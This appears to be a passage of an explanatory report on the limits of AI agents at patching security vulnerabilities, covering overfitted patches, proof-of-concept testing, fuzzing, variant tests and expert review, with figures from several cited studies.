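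Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could repair Java code they were less likely to recognise. Help Net Security's *LLM vulnerability patching skills remain limited* (2025) reports that at least one model fixed eight of 15 real flaws, but only ten of 41 versions in which the researchers had altered the surrounding code. Each model had one attempt and saw only the faulty function, so a modern agent that can explore a whole project should do better.

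### Why a blocked attack and passing tests prove little

Help Net Security describes two possible patches for a bug in PHP, a programming language for websites. Both pass PHP's existing tests. The first corrects the logic as the maintainers did. The second rejects any unusual-looking input with an error. That prevents the crash, but some legitimate calls now fail too.

This isn't surprising, because developers write most tests before they know about a flaw. If the tests had covered that part of the program well, they might have exposed the flaw. The test the maintainers wrote for their own fix does distinguish the two PHP patches, but no such test exists yet for a new vulnerability.

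Blocking the proof of concept is also weak evidence that a patch fixes the flaw, because the proof of concept tries only one route. *P2Patch* (2026) presents a system that attacks its own patches. Once a patch blocks the proof of concept, the system searches for another input that reaches the same flaw and runs it to confirm that it works. It found at least one such input in 41% of runs. A system that stopped after blocking the first attack would have accepted those patches. The true share of incomplete fixes could be higher, since the search may have missed some routes.

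Letting an agent retry until it passes can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent has misunderstood a flaw, and each of its attempts has a 30% chance of hiding the crash without fixing the cause. If it has up to three attempts, the chance that a wrong patch gets through is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Programmers call a patch overfitted when it passes a particular test without fixing the underlying problem. Retries can help an agent produce such a patch, but they also help an agent that has understood the flaw and made a small mistake, so improving the test is better than allowing fewer attempts.

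A team that accepts many patches is likely to accept a wrong one, even if the error rate is low. If 80% of accepted patches are correct, as in Team Atlanta's best case, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten patches for ten different flaws are all correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### What fuzzing, variant tests and expert review add

Team Atlanta classified the errors in the 145 wrong patches that had passed every automated check. Some patches had more than one kind of error, and the reviewers disagreed on four of the patches. The main kinds of error need different tests.

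| Error | Patches | Test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal functions | 55 | Compare the old and new versions on ordinary inputs |
| Hid the symptom and left the cause | 38 | Try other routes to the same flaw |
| Added a check that was missing a condition or too weak | 28 | Fuzzing around the limit |
| Misused a function or data type | 15 | Review by someone who knows the code |
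| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Review by someone who knows the code |

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. After a fix, a tester can start from the proof of concept and alter it in thousands of ways. This should catch patches like the ones Team Atlanta found that limited how much memory a request could claim but set the limit far too high. However, fuzzing usually misses faults that don't cause a crash. To catch the Spring AI flaw, the tester would also need a check that reports when the program runs unexpected code.

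Comparing the program before and after a patch can catch mistakes that fuzzing alone would miss because they don't cause a crash. For example, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but made the function stop early, which skipped the rest of its work. Both versions should give the same outputs for the same ordinary inputs, and any difference needs an explanation.

AI-written patches often fix the path in the proof of concept but miss a parallel one. Even flyingpenguin, which disputes most of 1Password's conclusions, accepts that the models often did this. Variant tests, which P2Patch automates, address this weakness. The tester should hide some variants from the agent, just as developers keep some jailbreaks out of a filter's training data.

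Team Atlanta also tried producing several patches for each flaw and having a model choose among those that passed the automated checks. The chosen patches were consistently at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. However, agents often fail on the same flaws, and the 145 wrong patches were concentrated on 34 of the 63. If all three candidates are wrong, the model has no correct patch to choose.

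Avoiding some mistakes requires knowledge that isn't in the code around the flaw. In one challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, many agents relied on a function that reports a packet's length. The sender writes that length into the packet, so an attacker can set it to any number. In another, based on the Log4j logging library, many agents limited remote lookups to a list of approved protocols, when the right fix was to turn those lookups off entirely.

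Anthropic told 1Password that developers should verify patches by running them as well as reading them, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's original authors, warns that reviewers may also stop paying close attention to AI-written code (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*). One simple precaution is for the reviewer to write down the root cause and the expected fix before opening the patch, then investigate any difference between that note and the patch.
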